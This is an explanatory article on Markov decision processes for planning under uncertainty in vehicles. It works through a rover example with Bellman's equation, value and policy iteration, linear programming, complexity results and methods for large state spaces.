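# Markov Decision Processes for Planning Under Uncertainty in Self-Driving Cars, Aircraft and Space Probes

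## What is a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who takes a series of actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The model lists the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability of every outcome, and a number for how good or bad that outcome is. Solving an MDP means finding the way of acting that gives the highest total of these numbers on average. The model emerged in the 1950s from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, stores and armed forces. Ecologists, economists, health planners and telecommunications engineers have since used it.

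Markov decision processes have many uses in vehicles that steer themselves. The software has to choose an action even though no sensor can measure whether the driver ahead is about to brake or how a patch of sand will behave under the wheels.

### Why a list of actions is not enough

An imaginary rover starts at its Base and has to reach a Goal. It can cross a field of sand, which takes 1 day and works with probability 0.8; otherwise the rover ends up Stuck. It can also go round over rock, which takes 3 days and always works. A Stuck rover can try a "gentle" manoeuvre, which takes 2 days and returns it to Base with probability 0.5; otherwise it stays Stuck. It can also try a "force" manoeuvre, which takes 1 day and returns it to Base with probability 0.9; otherwise the manoeuvre wrecks the rover, which is then Lost. Reaching the Goal earns 10 points, wrecking the rover loses 50, and each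 day deducts 1.

Suppose the operators on Earth send up a list: sand, gentle, sand. Eight times in ten, the first entry finishes the job. In the other two cases the rover tries to free itself, and half the time it fails. The next instruction is then to drive across the sand, which a Stuck rover cannot do. A longer list would not help, because the right fourth entry depends on how the third one turned out, which the operators cannot know when they write the list. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, argues that only an omniscient agent could settle on a fixed sequence of steps, and that any other agent should plan how to react. The operators need a policy, which is a rule that covers each case (at Base do this, when Stuck do that).

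The American mathematician Richard Bellman reached the same idea by counting possible sequences of decisions. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes the classical way to solve a problem with many stages, which is to work out what every possible sequence would earn and keep the best. With two choices at each of twenty stages, there are more than a million sequences. When a decision determines only the probabilities of what happens next, Bellman judged this approach "virtually impossible". He reasoned that a decision-maker doesn't have to settle future decisions in advance and needs only a prescription that gives the present decision from the present state. For the rover, that prescription has two entries.

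Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, that when every action has a predictable result, the best fixed sequence of actions does exactly as well as the best policy, because the states the robot will pass through can be worked out in advance. Control engineers call the fixed sequence "open-loop" and the policy "closed-loop". When outcomes are random, it makes no sense to look for a single best trajectory, because the same policy can lead to a range of trajectories.

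### The parts of the model

The state, written s, is everything the model records about the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment. The rover has four states: Base, Stuck, Goal and Lost, and the task ends on reaching either of the last two. In each state the planner chooses an action, a, from those available there. The transition model, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the vehicle takes action a in state s. For any one state and action these probabilities add up to 1. The reward, R(s, a, s′), is the number the planner receives for that step, and a cost is simply a negative reward. Written out in full, the rover's MDP fits in seven lines:

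| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | sand | Goal | 0.8 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| Base | sand | Stuck | 0.2 | −1 |
| Base | rock | Goal | 1 | −3 + 10 = 7 |
| Stuck | gentle | Base | 0.5 | −2 |
| Stuck | gentle | Stuck | 0.5 | −2 |
| Stuck | force | Base | 0.9 | −1 |
| Stuck | force | Lost | 0.1 | −1 − 50 = −51 |

Planners use rewards instead of a simple instruction such as "reach the Goal" because they usually cannot guarantee success under uncertainty, and some failures are much worse than others. Even maximising the probability of success can be a poor aim. *Planning with Uncertainty* gives the example of someone whose only goal is to minimise the probability of injury in a car accident. That person would never get into a car, or even walk down a pavement. Rewards let the designers specify how bad a delay is compared with a disaster. The rover's designers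 have decided that losing the machine is as bad as fifty days of waiting. This is a human judgement, and a bad one can make a planner choose poorly even if its mathematics is correct.

States and actions can also take continuous values. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes a mobile robot docking at a station. Its state is a pair of real numbers, the remaining distance and the speed, and its action is any acceleration up to a limit. Probabilities then become densities and sums become integrals, but the structure stays the same.

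A policy, π, gives an action π(s) for every state. The rover has two choices at Base and two when Stuck, so it has four policies. More complex rules could use the whole history or choose actions at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of introductory notes, allows for both, but says that a randomised policy may be hard to defend to practitioners. A hospital, for instance, would have to explain why a random number generator had picked a patient's treatment. Such rules are unnecessary in an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, because at least one of the best policies picks a definite action from the present state alone or, if there is a deadline, from the present state and the time left.

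### Horizon, discounting and value

One run of the rover produces a string of rewards, and the planner cares about their total. How to form that total depends on the horizon, meaning the number of steps that count. With a finite horizon of T steps the total is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

sometimes with an extra reward or penalty for the state in which things end. Gammelli and colleagues set their students a problem of this kind. A drone must fly across a grid past a storm, which may blow it off course, and it has fuel for only T steps. Each step away from the destination costs 1, and a drone that has not arrived when the fuel runs out crashes, at a cost of 100. With a deadline like this, the best action can depend on the clock. A detour round the storm may be sensible with a full tank and fatal with a nearly empty one.

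Other tasks have no natural end, and a sum of infinitely many rewards may grow without limit. The usual cure is a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which the planner multiplies each further step's reward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the planner effectively looks, which can matter a good deal for a vehicle. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 50 points fifty steps ahead counts as about a quarter of a point today. Lee stresses that γ is part of the objective and has nothing to do with the physical length of a time step, so an engineer who shortens the steps without changing γ also shortens the planner's effective horizon in real time.

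The rover's problem has no deadline and no discounting (γ = 1). Its totals are still finite because, under each of the four policies, the rover eventually reaches Goal or Lost with probability 1.

The total still varies from run to run. Suppose the rover always takes the sand and always frees itself gently. In 80% of runs from Base it arrives at once and scores 9. In 8% it gets stuck, frees itself at the first attempt, crosses at the second and scores −1 − 2 + 9 = 6. In 4% it needs two attempts to get free and scores 4, and the rarer stories go on indefinitely. To compare policies, the planner needs one number for each, and it uses the average. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected total reward from s onward:

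Vπ(s) = E[ G | the vehicle starts in s and follows π ].

The best policy is the one with the highest value. For the rover, this is whichever of its four policies has the highest value from Base and from Stuck. Bellman's equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it, so we can find the best policy without working through every possible sequence of events.

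Ranking policies by their average score is a choice, which Gammelli and colleagues call "risk-neutral". Under the policy that takes the sand and uses force whenever the rover is Stuck, the rover has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 probability of ending up Lost on its first crossing, with a score of −52. The average weights this outcome by its probability. An operator with only one rover might want to give it more weight, but in a plain MDP the only way to do so is to change the reward.

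### The Markov property

The word "Markov" in the name stands for one assumption, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Given the present state and action, the earlier history tells nothing more about what comes next:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The next reward must also depend only on the present state and action. Without this assumption, a policy based only on the present state could miss useful information, and the transition table could not be a plain list of probabilities.

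It is better to treat the Markov assumption as a test of the state the modeller has chosen, although people often read it as a claim about whether the process itself has memory. Two cars might each be 30 metres short of a stop line, one moving at 5 metres per second and the other at 20. Under hard braking (8 metres per second squared), the slow car needs less than 2 metres to stop and the fast one needs 25. A model whose state is position alone puts both cars in the same state, so it makes the same prediction for both. Their history would distinguish them, because a second earlier, at steady speed, the slow car was 35 metres from the line and the fast one 50. The Markov property therefore fails, since the past holds information that the state lacks. If the modeller adds speed to the state, the earlier positions provide no further information and the property holds, at least in this example,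 even though nothing about the cars has changed.

Lee's docking robot also shows why the state must include speed. Its next position is p + hv plus some random noise, where p is the present position, v the speed and h the length of the time step, so predicting it requires both position and speed. *Markov Decision Problems*, a set of course notes, traces the idea to classical mechanics, where a body's positions and momenta, together with the forces on it, are enough to predict its motion without knowing its past.

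How much detail the state needs depends on the task. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic, and that the modeller can leave out the engine, tyres and suspension. A model of a racing car needs those details because they determine the outcome.

A Markov decision process can model wear and tear if its state records the history that affects future breakdowns. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, the paper that gave the model its name, considers a factory machine that may produce a good item, produce a defective one or break down, with odds that worsen as its parts age. The manager has to decide when to inspect, repair or replace. For each possible source of trouble, the state records how many items the machine has made since someone last checked that source. These counts contain all the history that affects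 the next breakdown, so the manager can ignore the rest.

The rover's table passes the test only because the example stipulates that each attempt to cross the sand succeeds with probability 0.8. On a real planet, if the rover got stuck, its operators would learn something about that sand and would surely trust the second crossing less than the first. A modeller could repair this by splitting Base into two states, "Base, sand untried" and "Base, stuck once before", with a lower probability of success in the second. Repairs like this one are nearly always available, but they add states, and the number of states can grow very quickly.

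Raw sensor readings often lack the Markov property, since one camera image shows where things are but not how fast they move. Engineers commonly combine the last few readings into an approximate state, but Lee cautions that this does not guarantee the Markov property. When the sensors leave the true state completely hidden, the planner has to work with probabilities over states, which requires a larger model.

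### Markov chains, deterministic planning and reinforcement learning

An MDP is easy to confuse with a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no actions, as the definitions in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) show. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a chain, because no choices remain. If the rover always takes the sand and always frees itself gently, it moves from Base to Goal with probability 0.8 and to Stuck with probability 0.2. From Stuck, it moves to Base or stays put with probability 0.5 each. If the rewards are kept, the result is a Markov reward process, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains. Fixing the policy helps when checking a finished vehicle, because a chain is much simpler to analyse than a decision problem.

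Deterministic planning, such as finding the shortest route on a road map, is the special case of a Markov decision process in which every transition has probability 1. The rover's problem would be deterministic if it drove only over rock. Bellman noted in 1954 that his equations for random processes already covered deterministic ones.

Reinforcement learning (RL) differs from planning in what is known at the start, though both usually state the problem as an MDP. In planning, the transition model and the rewards are given, and the computer works out a policy from them. In RL, the model is missing or incomplete, and the software learns a policy from experience, in simulation or in the real world. The difference matters in practice because an RL system that did not know the figures in the rover's table would have to discover them by trying the actions, including the one that wrecks the rover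 one time in ten. Gammelli and colleagues describe the resulting tension between exploring unfamiliar actions and exploiting those that have already worked well. If a spacecraft cannot be replaced, this exploration has to happen in a simulator.

### Origins

Bellman started on these problems in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. A colleague, Ed Paxson, suggested that he study decisions made in many stages. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) collects Bellman's own account of what followed. Bellman built his theory for processes with random outcomes, and only later saw that it also applied to the control of predictable machines. The form of the solution struck him, because he had expected a set of numbers or a function of time and instead found "a rule telling the decisionmaker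 what to do; a policy".

Bellman's short 1957 paper is mostly about processes that run for many stages. He proved that, under certain conditions, the best total reward over N stages grows in proportion to N, and the best policy settles into a steady one as N increases. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on stochastic games already contained a method for solving MDPs as a special case, though people recognised this only later.

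Ronald Howard, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met Bellman while working on long-run policies of the same kind. His 1960 book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, includes an example of a taxi driver who works three towns and must decide in each whether to cruise for passengers, queue at a cab stand or, in two of the towns, pull over and wait for a radio call. In his doctoral work, Howard developed policy iteration, which starts from any policy and improves it until no improvement remains. According to INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by four of Howard's colleagues and former students, Bellman called policy iteration the most important method of successive approximation.

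## How is the best policy computed?

With only four policies, the rover's problem is small enough to solve by comparing them all:

| At Base | When Stuck | Value from Base | Value from Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | gentle | 7 | 3 |
| rock | force | 7 | 0.3 |
| sand | force | 7.07 | 0.37 |
| sand | gentle | 7.75 | 3.75 |

The rover should cross the sand and, if it gets stuck, free itself gently. Thirty states with two actions each already allow more than a billion policies, so for larger problems planners use Bellman's equation instead of comparing every policy.

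### Bellman's equation

The total reward from a state is the next reward plus the discounted total of everything after it, G = r₁ + γG′. Averaging both sides under a policy π gives one equation for each state:

Vπ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) [ R(s, π(s), s′) + γVπ(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

To find the best policy, write V\*(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s. Suppose the vehicle takes action a and arrives in s′. By the Markov property, nothing that happened earlier affects what it can earn from there, so the most it can expect is V\*(s′). Taking a and then acting as well as possible is therefore worth

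Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) ],

and the best the vehicle can do in s is to take the action with the highest such number:

V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s, a).

This is Bellman's optimality equation. For the rover, where γ = 1 and nothing follows Goal or Lost, it comes to

V\*(Base) = max { 7 + 0.2 V\*(Stuck), 7 }

V\*(Stuck) = max { −2 + 0.5 V\*(Base) + 0.5 V\*(Stuck), −6 + 0.9 V\*(Base) }.

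The entries in the first line are for sand and rock, and those in the second are for gentle and force. The 7 for sand is its average immediate reward, 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1), and the −6 for force is its average immediate reward, 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−51).

An optimal policy can also ignore history, because the right-hand side of the equation contains the present state but nothing about how the vehicle got there. A rover that returns to Base after a week in the sand can't recover the points it lost, but it faces the same choices, with the same odds, as a rover that has just landed.

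Choosing at random doesn't help either. A rover that tossed a coin at Base between sand (worth 7.75) and rock (worth 7) would expect 7.375, and an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. If two actions tie, the planner can pick either. The planner also never has to accept a lower value in one state to get a higher value in another, because taking the best action in one state never lowers the value of any other. In the table of four policies, for example, "sand, gentle" has the highest value in both columns.

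### Value iteration

Because of the "max", the planner can't solve these equations by ordinary algebra without first knowing which actions win. Value iteration starts from any guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. One pass over all the states is a sweep. Starting from zero, the rover's sweeps run as follows:

| Sweep | sand | rock | gentle | force | New (Base, Stuck) |
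|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | −2 | −6 | (7, −2) |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | (7, 0.5) |
| 3 | 7.1 | 7 | 1.75 | 0.3 | (7.1, 1.75) |
| 4 | 7.35 | 7 | 2.425 | 0.39 | (7.35, 2.425) |
| limit | 7.75 | 7 | 3.75 | 0.975 | (7.75, 3.75) |

Since the values start at zero, after k sweeps they are the best expected totals for a rover with k actions left. With two actions left, rock is the right choice, because a rover that got stuck in the sand would have time to free itself but not to cross again. With three left, the sand is worth the risk. A planner with a deadline therefore does one sweep per remaining step and stores the best action from each sweep. For very long deadlines, *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems* (Tseng, 1990) shows how to find a nearly optimal solution in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

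The best action in each state stops changing at the third sweep, but the values don't come within 0.01 of their limits until the sixteenth. The policy depends only on how the actions rank, so it is often right long before the values are accurate.

Repeated sweeps converge to V\* whenever γ is below 1. Suppose two tables of values differ by at most d in any state, and both are swept once. Each action's score is its average reward, which is the same for both tables, plus γ times an average of the next states' values. Those averages differ by at most d, so the scores differ by at most γd. Taking the highest score in each state cannot widen that gap, so the new tables also differ by at most γd. An operation that shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction. If one of the tables is V\*, which a sweep leaves unchanged, the largest error in the other is multiplied by at most γ at every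 sweep, and after k sweeps it is at most γᵏ times its initial size. The same argument shows that Bellman's equation has only one solution, because a sweep would leave two different solutions unchanged but also have to shrink the difference between them, which is impossible.

This bound alone doesn't tell a programmer when to stop, because nobody knows the starting error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a usable test: once a sweep changes no entry by more than ε(1 − γ), every entry before that sweep was already within ε of its true value. A policy that picks the highest-scoring actions at that point falls short of the optimum by at most 2ε. If the largest change in the first sweep is c, the test succeeds after at most about

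(1/(1 − γ)) × ln( c / (ε(1 − γ)) )

sweeps. With c = 10 and ε = 0.01, that means 93 sweeps for γ = 0.9, 1,152 for γ = 0.99 and 13,816 for γ = 0.999. Looking further ahead is expensive. An engineer who halves the time step, and moves γ closer to 1 so that the planner looks equally far ahead in real time, roughly doubles the number of sweeps.

These figures are worst cases. Howard showed in 1960 that value iteration converges as slowly as γ allows on some MDPs, as *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) recounts. One example is a single state that leads back to itself with a reward of 1, where the error is multiplied by exactly γ in each iteration. This error doesn't affect the choice of action, because adding the same amount to every state's value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. *Revisiting Value Iteration* therefore measures only errors in the differences between states' values. It proves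 that, for a class of MDPs, this error keeps shrinking by a constant factor even without discounting, when the aim is the best long-run average reward.

Programmers can also speed up the computation by using each new value as soon as they have it. If the rover's planner updates Base first and uses the new figure for Stuck in the same sweep, it reaches (7.3, 2.4) after two sweeps, almost what the ordinary method reaches after four.

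### Why the rover needs no discount

The rover's γ is 1, so the contraction argument shows only that errors don't grow. The values still converge because the task always has a chance of ending within two actions. Suppose a Stuck rover tries the gentle manoeuvre. Half the time it stays Stuck, and half the time it returns to Base, from where the sand sends it back to Stuck one time in five. The probability that it is still going after two actions is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and no other choice of actions, from either state, makes it higher. Two sweeps therefore multiply the largest error by at most 0.6, so the chance of ending shrinks errors as a discount factor below 1 would. In practice, once the policy has settled, each sweep multiplies the error by about 0.65.

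This depends on every policy finishing eventually. If the designers added a "wait" action at Base that lost no points and changed nothing, Bellman's equation would have false solutions, such as 100 for Base and 96 for Stuck, because if Base is worth 100, waiting there is also worth 100. Value iteration started from those values would never change them. Subtracting a point a day for waiting, as for everything else, removes the false solutions.

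### Policy iteration

Howard's method works directly on the policy, alternating between two steps. It first evaluates the current policy by solving a set of linear equations, which are linear because fixing the policy removes the "max". It then searches each state for an action that would do better than the current one, assuming that the vehicle follows the current policy afterwards.

The rover's initial policy is "rock" in Base and "gentle" in Stuck. Under this policy, V(Base) = 7 and V(Stuck) = −2 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.5V(Stuck), so V(Stuck) = 3. From Base, taking the sand once and then returning to the initial policy is worth 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.6. This is more than 7, so the method switches Base to "sand". From Stuck, using force once and then returning to the initial policy is worth −6 + 0.9 × 7 = 0.3. This is less than 3, so Stuck keeps "gentle".

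Evaluating the new policy means solving V(Base) = 7 + 0.2V(Stuck) and V(Stuck) = V(Base) − 4, which gives V(Base) = 7.75 and V(Stuck) = 3.75. Rock is still worth 7 and force is worth 0.975. Neither is an improvement, so the values satisfy Bellman's equation and the method stops with the exact answer.

The value of Base rose to 7.75, above the 7.6 calculated for taking the sand once and then going back to rock, because the new policy repeats the gain every time the rover returns to Base. Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, states the general rule that switching any selection of improving actions raises the value of at least one state and lowers none. The method therefore never returns to a policy it has left, and it must finish because there are finitely many policies.

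Each round takes more computation than a sweep, because evaluating the policy requires solving a system of simultaneous equations, one for each state. A common compromise is to replace the exact solution with a few sweeps that keep the policy fixed.

### The linear programme

Linear programming is the problem of making a weighted sum of unknowns as large or as small as possible while respecting a list of linear inequalities. An MDP fits this form because the largest of several numbers is also the smallest number that is at least as big as each of them. The planner can therefore replace each "max" with one inequality per action. For the rover, this means minimising V(Base) + V(Stuck) subject to

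- V(Base) ≥ 7 + 0.2 V(Stuck)
- V(Base) ≥ 7
- V(Stuck) ≥ −2 + 0.5 V(Base) + 0.5 V(Stuck)
- V(Stuck) ≥ −6 + 0.9 V(Base).

The minimum is at (7.75, 3.75), where the inequalities for sand and gentle hold with equality and those for rock and force are strict. Sand and gentle are therefore the best actions.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal total. In the dual of an MDP, the unknowns are the expected numbers of times the vehicle takes each action in each state, and the constraints require it to leave each state as often as it enters. Starting from Base, the best policy crosses the sand 1.25 times on average and tries the gentle manoeuvre 0.5 times. The total is 1.25 × 7 − 0.5 × 2 = 7.75, as before. Because the unknowns are expected counts, designers can limit the expected number of dangerous events by adding one inequality.

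### How the work grows with the problem

A sweep takes one multiplication for each line of the transition table, or seven for the rover. If any state can follow any other, the table has S × A lines, where S is the number of states and A is the number of state-action pairs. With a thousand states and ten actions in each, the table has at most ten million lines, which a laptop can process in a fraction of a second. Evaluating a policy exactly by standard Gaussian elimination takes about S³ operations, or a billion in this example. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) gives about S to the power 2.372 as the best theoretical figure.

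Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) considers three kinds of MDP: finite-horizon, discounted, and long-run average cost. All three were already known to be solvable in polynomial time, and the paper proved that they are also "complete for P". This means that if any of them could be solved very fast by using many processors at once, so could every problem solvable in polynomial time, which theorists think is unlikely. A planner can still divide the states among processors within a single sweep, but each sweep has to wait for the one before. Without randomness, all three kinds are easy to solve in parallel.

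The classical polynomial methods for linear programmes take more steps when the model's probabilities and rewards have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many numbers there are. Ye (2011), in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*, proved that Howard's policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. He proved the same for the simplex method, George Dantzig's classic algorithm for linear programmes, if each step changes only the action with the largest estimated improvement. This was surprising because the same version of the simplex method can take exponentially long on linear programmes in general. Ye extended the proof to undiscounted processes that are sure to die out at a minimum rate, including the rover's.

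The bounds for policy iteration assume a fixed discount factor γ. They grow without limit as γ approaches 1, and for a long time nobody knew whether the method itself also slowed down. Mansour and Singh (1999), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, could show only that with two actions per state and n states it needs at most about 2ⁿ/n rounds, or about 36 million for thirty states. They suspected that the true maximum was much lower. Fearnley then built undiscounted MDPs on which the number of rounds grows exponentially. Each policy in his construction represents a binary number, and the rewards force policy iteration to count through all of them. Nobody expects such a problem to arise in a vehicle, and Fearnley noted that the method works well in practice.

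Howard's policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds even when every action has a predictable result and each state has at most two actions. Zhong and Ye (2026) proved this in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, settling a question left open by Post and Ye (2012). That earlier paper, *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, proved that Dantzig's rule, which changes the action in one state at a time, is fast for these problems whatever the discount factor. Howard's method changes every state at once, each on the assumption that the others will stay as they are, and Zhong and Ye attribute the delay to this "algorithmic anarchy". Their examples are far from anything an engineer would build. The smallest has 363 states and a discount factor that starts with more than two hundred nines after the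 decimal point. Ye's guarantee for a fixed discount factor, such as 0.99, still holds.

In 2026, Graur and colleagues found faster exact algorithms for discounted MDPs. Their method solves the problem roughly, uses the rough values to prove that some action belongs to no optimal policy, deletes that action and repeats. Comparing against a randomly chosen policy lets it delete more actions per round, so the number of rounds grows roughly with the number of states instead of the number of state-action pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, one version needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations for a thousand states with ten actions each, while an exact method that Ye published in 2005 needs 10¹⁶. Both operation counts depend only logarithmically on how close γ is to 1.

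The more famous result concerns linear programming as a whole. On October 20, 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still described a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programmes as an open question. About five weeks later, OpenAI published such an algorithm, produced by an AI model, with a machine-checked proof, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). Since an MDP can be written as a linear programme, MDPs now have a strongly polynomial algorithm for every discount factor, however close to 1.

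The same batch of papers disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls this conjecture and the linear programming question the two big open problems in optimisation. The conjecture held that a reasonably short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its disproof is bad news for the simplex method, which moves along such edges, but doesn't affect discounted MDPs. Their corners are policies and a step along an edge changes the action in one state, so a path of at most S steps always leads to the best policy, and the only difficulty is choosing the steps well.

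### The curse of dimensionality

All these guarantees express the amount of computation in terms of the number of states, and for a vehicle that number is the main difficulty. A model of a car with another car beside it might describe each by five variables: position along the road, position across it, speed, heading and steering angle. If each of the ten variables is divided into ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ states, and storing one value for each takes 80 gigabytes. Even this division is coarse, because it splits a 100-metre stretch of road into cells 10 metres long, each big enough for two cars.

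Time is a bigger problem than storage. If each variable can stay at its level or move up or down by one in each step, every action has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible results. With five actions, a sweep takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. At a trillion multiplications a second, one sweep takes 49 minutes, and the 93 sweeps that γ = 0.9 may require take just over three days. Doubling the number of levels, which makes the cells 5 metres long, multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The values then fill 82 terabytes, one sweep takes five weeks, and the whole calculation takes nearly nine years.

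Each extra variable multiplies the number of states, and Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. A faster algorithm of the same kind would not remove it. Engineers can describe the two cars in a page of equations, but the guarantees of polynomial running time are based on the size of the full table of states that those equations imply. For MDPs written in such a compact form, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal with a required probability is, in general, complete for exponential time, so no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman and colleagues (1995) concluded that MDPs can be solved efficiently in theory but that large ones need further practical methods, which they looked for in the structure of particular problems. In the two-car example, one car's steering angle does not directly affect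 the other's next position, but a plain table makes no use of that fact.

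## What can be done when there are too many states?

Value iteration and policy iteration compute a value for every state, and the two-car example had ten billion states. The car only needs an action for the state it is in, and it will never reach most of the others. Methods for large problems therefore try to avoid working on states that don't matter. Some plan offline, computing a whole policy before operation, while others plan online, computing the next action while the vehicle is running. In *Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments*, a thesis on mobile robots, Budd (2025) treats replanning as a hybrid of the two, in which the robot follows one policy for a while and then computes a new one from scratch.

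### Heuristic search

A heuristic is a quick estimate of a state's value. In heuristic search, the planner starts from the current state, uses the heuristic for states it has not yet examined, and computes accurate values only where they could change its choice. The heuristic is "admissible" if it is never pessimistic, which for rewards means it never underestimates a state's true value.

One way to get an admissible heuristic is to pretend that the vehicle can choose the outcome of each action. Bonet and Hansen, in *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, call this the min-min relaxation, and it leaves an ordinary shortest-path problem, which is much easier to solve. For the rover, the sand would then always lead to the Goal, so Base would be worth 9. A Stuck rover could use force safely and then cross, so Stuck would be worth −1 + 9 = 8. The true values are 7.75 for Base and 3.75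 for Stuck.

With these estimates, the planner scores the sand at 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.6 and the rock at 7, so it explores the sand route further. At Stuck, gentle now scores 6.3 and force 1.74. As the planner repeats these updates, the values of the sand and Stuck fall towards 7.75 and 3.75 but never go below them, because applying Bellman's equation to overestimates gives overestimates. Suppose the rock route led into a canyon with a million states of its own, and the heuristic valued that route at 7. The planner would never examine the canyon, and its plan would be no worse, because the rock route can't be worth more than 7 and the sand is worth at least 7.75.

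A pessimistic heuristic can cause a lasting error. If it valued Stuck at −5, the sand would score 7 + 0.2 × (−5) = 6, and the planner would choose the rock instead. It would then never visit Stuck, so it would never correct the estimate.

The algorithms differ mainly in the order they visit states in. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which Barto, Bradtke and Singh published in 1995, makes simulated trips from the start. At each state it updates the value, takes the action that looks best and draws the next state at random. Its values converge for every state an optimal policy can reach, but it has no test for when to stop, and its trips seldom include unlikely outcomes. LAO\*, by Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), is more systematic. It keeps a graph of all the states the current best policy can reach, examines the states at the edge of the graph, and revises the values of the states that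 lead to them. It stops when the policy has no unexamined states left and the values have settled. The "L" stands for loops, such as the rover's trips between Base and Stuck, which the older algorithm AO\* could not handle.

Bonet and Geffner's *Labeled RTDP* keeps the simulated trips but labels states as solved. Once the values of a state and of every state reachable from it under the best-looking actions have almost stopped changing, the algorithm labels them all, and later trips end when they reach one. Bonet and Hansen review experiments on a set of racetrack problems, where labelled RTDP converged much faster than plain RTDP and somewhat faster than an improved LAO\*.

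With an admissible heuristic and enough time, these methods find a policy that is optimal from the start state. Engineers can prepare the heuristic before operation and run the search either then or on board. The finished policy has no entry for states that are unreachable under the model, so a vehicle that ends up in one has to search again. If time runs out early, the policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Some variants of RTDP keep a pessimistic estimate alongside the optimistic one, and the gap between the two limits how much worse than optimal an unfinished plan can be. Engineers can also speed up the search by inflating the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. This breaks admissibility, but *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025), which deals with hidden states, notes that the loss stays bounded.

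Bonet and Hansen caution that the relevant states are not always a small fraction of the total. After three steps, the two-car example could be in any of 7¹⁰ states (about 282 million), because each of its ten variables can have moved up to three levels in either direction. Heuristic search can ignore bad actions, but it has to include every possible result of a good one.

### Sparse sampling

The number of possible results matters much less if the planner draws a few at random. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume only that the planner has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. From the present state, the planner runs the simulator C times for each action. It does the same from every state that comes back, and continues until the tree is H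 steps deep. It then works backwards from the leaves, estimating each value as

V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ × (average of V̂ₕ₋₁ over the C sampled next states) }.

With k actions, C samples per action and H steps, this takes about (kC)ᴴ simulator calls. Five actions, ten samples and four steps take about 6 million calls, whether the model has ten billion states or infinitely many. The method works because the planner only has to estimate the average value of an action's results, not the probability of each of the 59,049 results. The number of samples required for a good estimate depends on how much the values vary, not on how many results there are.

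Kearns and colleagues proved that suitable choices of C and H bring the policy's expected total within any chosen ε of the optimum, from every state. However, the number of calls grows exponentially with the horizon H. Doubling H from four steps to eight in the same small example raises it from 6 million to 39 trillion. The values of C and H used in the proof are too large to be practical. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 out of a possible total of 10, the formulas give a tree 79 steps deep and about 10⁸⁷⁰ calls. Sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to roughly its square root, which is still far too long in this example.

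A planner that has only a simulator cannot, in general, avoid the exponential growth, however it uses the simulator. Kearns and colleagues consider a sequence of left-or-right choices with a reward hidden at the end of one random path. With 50 choices there are about 10¹⁵ paths, and the planner must try a large share of them to find the reward.

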